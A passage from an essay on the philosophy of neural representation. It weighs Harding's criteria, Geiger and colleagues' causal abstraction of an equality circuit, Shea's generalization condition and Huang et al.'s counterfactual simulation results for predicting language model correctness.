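- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding calls these building blocks, not necessary and sufficient conditions, because different theories of representation will fill them in differently.

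Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the objection that correlations are common and don't guarantee representation. A rock in the sun carries information about the temperature, just as a thermometer does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a natural response, that the thermometer has the function of representing temperature and the rock doesn't. In this terminology, information is whatever someone can learn from a state's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a representation may be false.

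The variable B₂ in the hierarchical equality algorithm, which is 1 if the second pair is equal and 0 otherwise, meets all three criteria. Suppose the second pair consists of two faces, each coded as 1 for smiling or 0 for frowning. B₂ carries information because it is 1 exactly when the expressions match. The algorithm uses this information when it compares B₂ with B₁ to produce its output. B₂ can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets B₂ to 0, the algorithm treats the expressions as different. If the first pair is equal, it then wrongly outputs "not alike". In the hand-built network, the units h₃ and h₄ match B₂, so if the suggestion above is right, they jointly represent whether the expressions match.

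That error occurs only when an experimenter causes it, and errors on ordinary inputs are harder to reconcile with a valid abstraction. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it classifies "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose that one activation is high for every noun except "waltzes". The most exact description is that it tracks nouns other than "waltzes", and it is never wrong under that description. To say that the activation misrepresents "waltzes", we have to prefer the description that it tracks nouns, which fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that attributing misrepresentation to a system requires preferring a less exact abstraction to a more exact one.

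*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria for representation. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. For example, a model could classify every word correctly and still misjudge a sentence because of a later step. This is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't help us decide whether the activation represents "noun" or "noun other than 'waltzes'", and the activation is wrong only if it represents "noun".

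A state's causal role counts as use only if the state plays that role when the network runs on ordinary inputs. Harding tests for use with an intervention that removes the information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. But an effect under intervention isn't always a sign of use. Patching a parasite feature, for instance, changes the output, although the network doesn't normally get its answers that way.

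### A variable with no unit of its own

Whether a valid abstraction identifies such roles depends on which maps we allow. The hard case is the circuit M\*. It computes the final answer, D₂, directly, but Geiger and colleagues translate it into the stepwise algorithm. Its other inner variable, D₁, records whether the first pair is equal. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair is equal, so the algorithm's variable for this, B₂, exists only in the translation, where it is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

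Setting B₂ in the algorithm means giving one variable a fixed value. In M\*, the value that D₂ needs depends on the first pair:

| First pair | D₁ | D₂ needed for B₂ = 1 | D₂ needed for B₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unequal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No fixed value of D₂ works in both rows, so we have to replace its rule. To set B₂ to 1, we make D₂ equal to 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise. To set B₂ to 0, we swap those two values. Either way, the last two inputs stop affecting the output, which is correct because they act only through B₂ in the algorithm. If we also fix B₁, D₂ gets a constant value. Geiger and colleagues work through the change for B₁ instead, although they describe it as setting B₁ to 0 and the replacements they print set it to 1.

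B₂ therefore corresponds to a way of calculating D₂ in M\*. The vehicle, if there is one, is an operation rather than a set of activations.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a variable like this satisfies all three of Harding's criteria. For B₂, the values of D₁ and D₂ together carry the information, changing B₂ changes the output as the algorithm predicts, and setting it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer. Vehicles in trained networks are also already quite abstract. After a rotation, a variable corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to any particular unit, so insisting on a part we can point to may seem arbitrary.

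On the other side, Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* describes a vehicle as, roughly, the particular material entity that carries some content. The rule for D₂ fits this description poorly because it stays the same on every input, whereas B₂ should be 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. The values of D₁ and D₂ do change, so the two together could be the vehicle. But D₁ has no effect on anything, and D₂ alone doesn't show whether the second pair is equal. An observer who looks at both can therefore get the information, but nothing later in the circuit uses it.

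The translation also makes representations too easy to find. We obtained B₂ by comparing D₂ with the result for the first pair. If we instead compare D₂ with whether A₁ = A₃, we learn whether A₂ = A₄, because on binary inputs the answer to the task is the same however we pair the inputs. M\* would then also represent whether A₂ = A₄, although it compares neither A₁ with A₃ nor A₂ with A₄ on the way to its answer. These objections are hard to answer if the question is how M\* works.

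Allowing only linear alignment maps would exclude this case. Suppose the output is "alike" when D₂ is above some threshold between 0 and 1, and we want a linear map that lets us swap B₂ alone. We start from a base with (D₁, D₂) = (0, 0). B₂ is 0 in sources at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so swapping it in from either one must raise D₂ above the threshold. With a linear map, swapping it in from a source at (1, 1) changes D₂ by the sum of those two changes, which also takes it above the threshold. But B₂ is 1 in that source, so the algorithm requires D₂ to stay below the threshold, and no linear map can satisfy all three conditions. Still, excluding one awkward example is not enough to justify allowing only linear maps.

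### Vehicles that support generalization

One justification comes from work on what carries content in connectionist networks. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea asks researchers to be explicit about these carriers, or vehicles, and proposes a way to individuate them. Geiger and colleagues report his suggestion that a vehicle could be a set of points in the activation space of a group of units. The idea has roots in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), where he proposes that clusters in this space bear content. Geiger and colleagues also credit Shea with the condition that we are justified in attributing representations to a network only if they play a pivotal role in how it generalizes.

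Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned the equality task with shapes and faces and then sees shapes and arrows that point up or down. If the child has a general state for "the second pair is the same", the arrows only have to produce the right value of that state, and the rest of the procedure works as before. If the child fails, the state represented, at best, sameness within a narrower range of things.

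A stepwise system that has to learn how to compare arrows has to learn four new cases, one for each pair of arrows. M\* has no separate comparison for the second pair, so it would have to learn sixteen cases, one for each combination of the four arrow pairs and the four shape pairs. The two systems differ in this way only if the comparison itself has to change. If up and down produce the old values of A₃ and A₄, M\* handles arrows as well as the algorithm does.

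The condition also makes representation depend on inputs the system may never receive, and on which of those inputs count as instances of the same task. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence and call the restriction sensible when the aim is to predict behaviour on unseen inputs. They add that an algorithm is more likely to guide predictions if its vehicles are native to how the system works, and that this may partly justify the focus on linear maps.

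### Predicting when a model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether locating a model's variables helps predict when its answers to new kinds of input will be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: the price test, indirect object identification, factual questions about entities, multiple-choice questions and an instruction-following task. They then changed the prompts without changing the correct procedure. For example, replacing the dollar sign with another currency in the price test reduced accuracy from 96% to 91%, and changing the language of the names in indirect object identification reduced it from 98% to 83%.

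Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, has three steps:

1. Use DAS on ordinary inputs to find the subspace that holds a variable.
2. Take the contents of this subspace from a test input, and insert them into several other inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how reliably the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The more reliable it is, the more likely the model's answer to the test input is to be right.

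In indirect object identification, for example, one variable is the order of the names. If inserting its value makes the model choose the corresponding name across many prompts, the model has probably computed the variable properly for the test input. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Where they tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best score:

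| Task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price test | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price test, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Instruction following | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Instruction following, greater length | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

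The probe predicted better on ordinary price prompts, but its score fell much further when the prompts used a new currency. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed versions, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation on the longer instruction-following prompts.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the probe in both the location it uses and what it does there. Another of their tests helps separate these differences by training the same kind of probe on the subspace that DAS had found. This probe averaged 0.78 over the ten changed versions, compared with 0.71 for the probe at the end of the prompt. With the new currency, moving the probe raised its score from 0.627 to 0.693, still well below counterfactual simulation's 0.856. The location therefore helps, but testing what the variable does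 there can help much more.

Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA but only weakly predicted whether the model would answer changed prompts correctly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest that when two candidate locations have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts correctness. That is reasonable for predicting mistakes but doubtful as a test of representation, because a state could represent the price correctly every time while a later step makes the answer wrong.

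The results support looking for variables that a model carries over to new inputs. They don't show that more contrived vehicles would generalize worse, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, with algorithms that earlier work had proposed and tested. Their method also still needs someone to supply an algorithm, although an incomplete one can be enough. For example, they modelled only the shared format of the multiple-choice questions, whose subjects range from law to algebra.

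### What fixes the content

Finding a vehicle does not determine what it represents. With binary inputs, B₂ is 1 when A₃ = A₄, and also when A₃ + A₄ is even, because these conditions agree in all four cases. The conditions differ if an input can also be 2, since 0 and 2 are unequal but have an even sum.

According to causal-role theories, a state's content comes from its causes and effects. This fits the four-step argument well, because abstractions describe causal roles. But Geiger and colleagues assume for their example that the inputs and outputs already have content. If A₃ and A₄ stood for arrows instead of faces, B₂ would represent sameness of direction, even if nothing inside the circuit changed. Internal roles can explain how content passes from the inputs to B₂, but not how the inputs got their content.

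According to teleological theories, a state represents what evolution, design or learning has given it the function of indicating, so an activation with the function of indicating nouns is wrong if it is low for "waltzes". This explains error without appealing to an experimenter, but it makes content depend on history. If a random number generator happened to produce BERT's exact weights, the resulting network would behave just like BERT, yet its states would have no functions and so no content. BERT itself was trained first to predict missing words and whether one sentence follows another, and only then to judge grammar, so it isn't obvious which stage gives a state its function. Harding also notes that some teleological theories don't count a mistake as misrepresentation if the system works properly and only the inputs are unusual.

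Shea's more recent theory, *varitel semantics*, ties content to tasks. As Harding summarises it, a component can represent a property if it carries correlational information about the property and this helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. This gives a reason to prefer the content "noun" to "noun other than 'waltzes'", because the exception explains none of BERT's successes. But the content depends on how we describe the task. For a network that only receives binary inputs, testing for equality and testing for an even sum are the same behaviour. Harding's criteria are also relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account should avoid this, although it is acceptable for particular applications.

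Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues for pluralism, the view that different systems may need different accounts of content. He also argues that facts outside a system partly determine how we should individuate its vehicles. If he is right, a mapping based only on internal causes can't locate vehicles, and the four-step argument fails as it stands. Shagrir's device, which computes AND or OR depending on how we group its voltages, shows why someone might look outside the system to decide between the groupings. Researchers already use outside facts when they choose an algorithm and a range of inputs, so the argument needs to state this dependence.

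Other philosophers ask what talk of representation is for. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* argues that it helps neuroscientists build and understand models of the brain's causal structure, and that we can explain how it helps without defining a property of representation. For example, place cells fire according to an animal's location, but their activity also correlates with the direction the animal is about to move. Neuroscientists who say these cells represent location are singling out one of several relations, which may not be the strongest correlation.

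Chirimuuta's *Evaluating Neural Representations* makes a similar case. The firing of a sensory neuron has many causes, including other neurons, the sense organ and an object in the world. Saying that the neuron represents a face lets researchers focus on the face and leave out the steps in between. William Ramsey has criticised this usage because such neurons lack determinate content. Chirimuuta leaves open whether they are really representations and asks what researchers gain by describing them that way. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* also offers an alternative to the standard view by distinguishing mathematical content from cognitive content. For B₂, the mathematical content might be a function of two bits, and the cognitive content might be that two faces have the same expression.

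Misrepresentation is also a problem for the view that representation talk is a modelling aid. If "noun" is only a useful label for an activation, then BERT's error about "waltzes" may just be a mismatch between the activation and the label. An engineer may not mind, because the label still suggests which activation to change to correct the answer. But someone who wants to know whether BERT itself misrepresented the word needs a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the researcher's choice of label.
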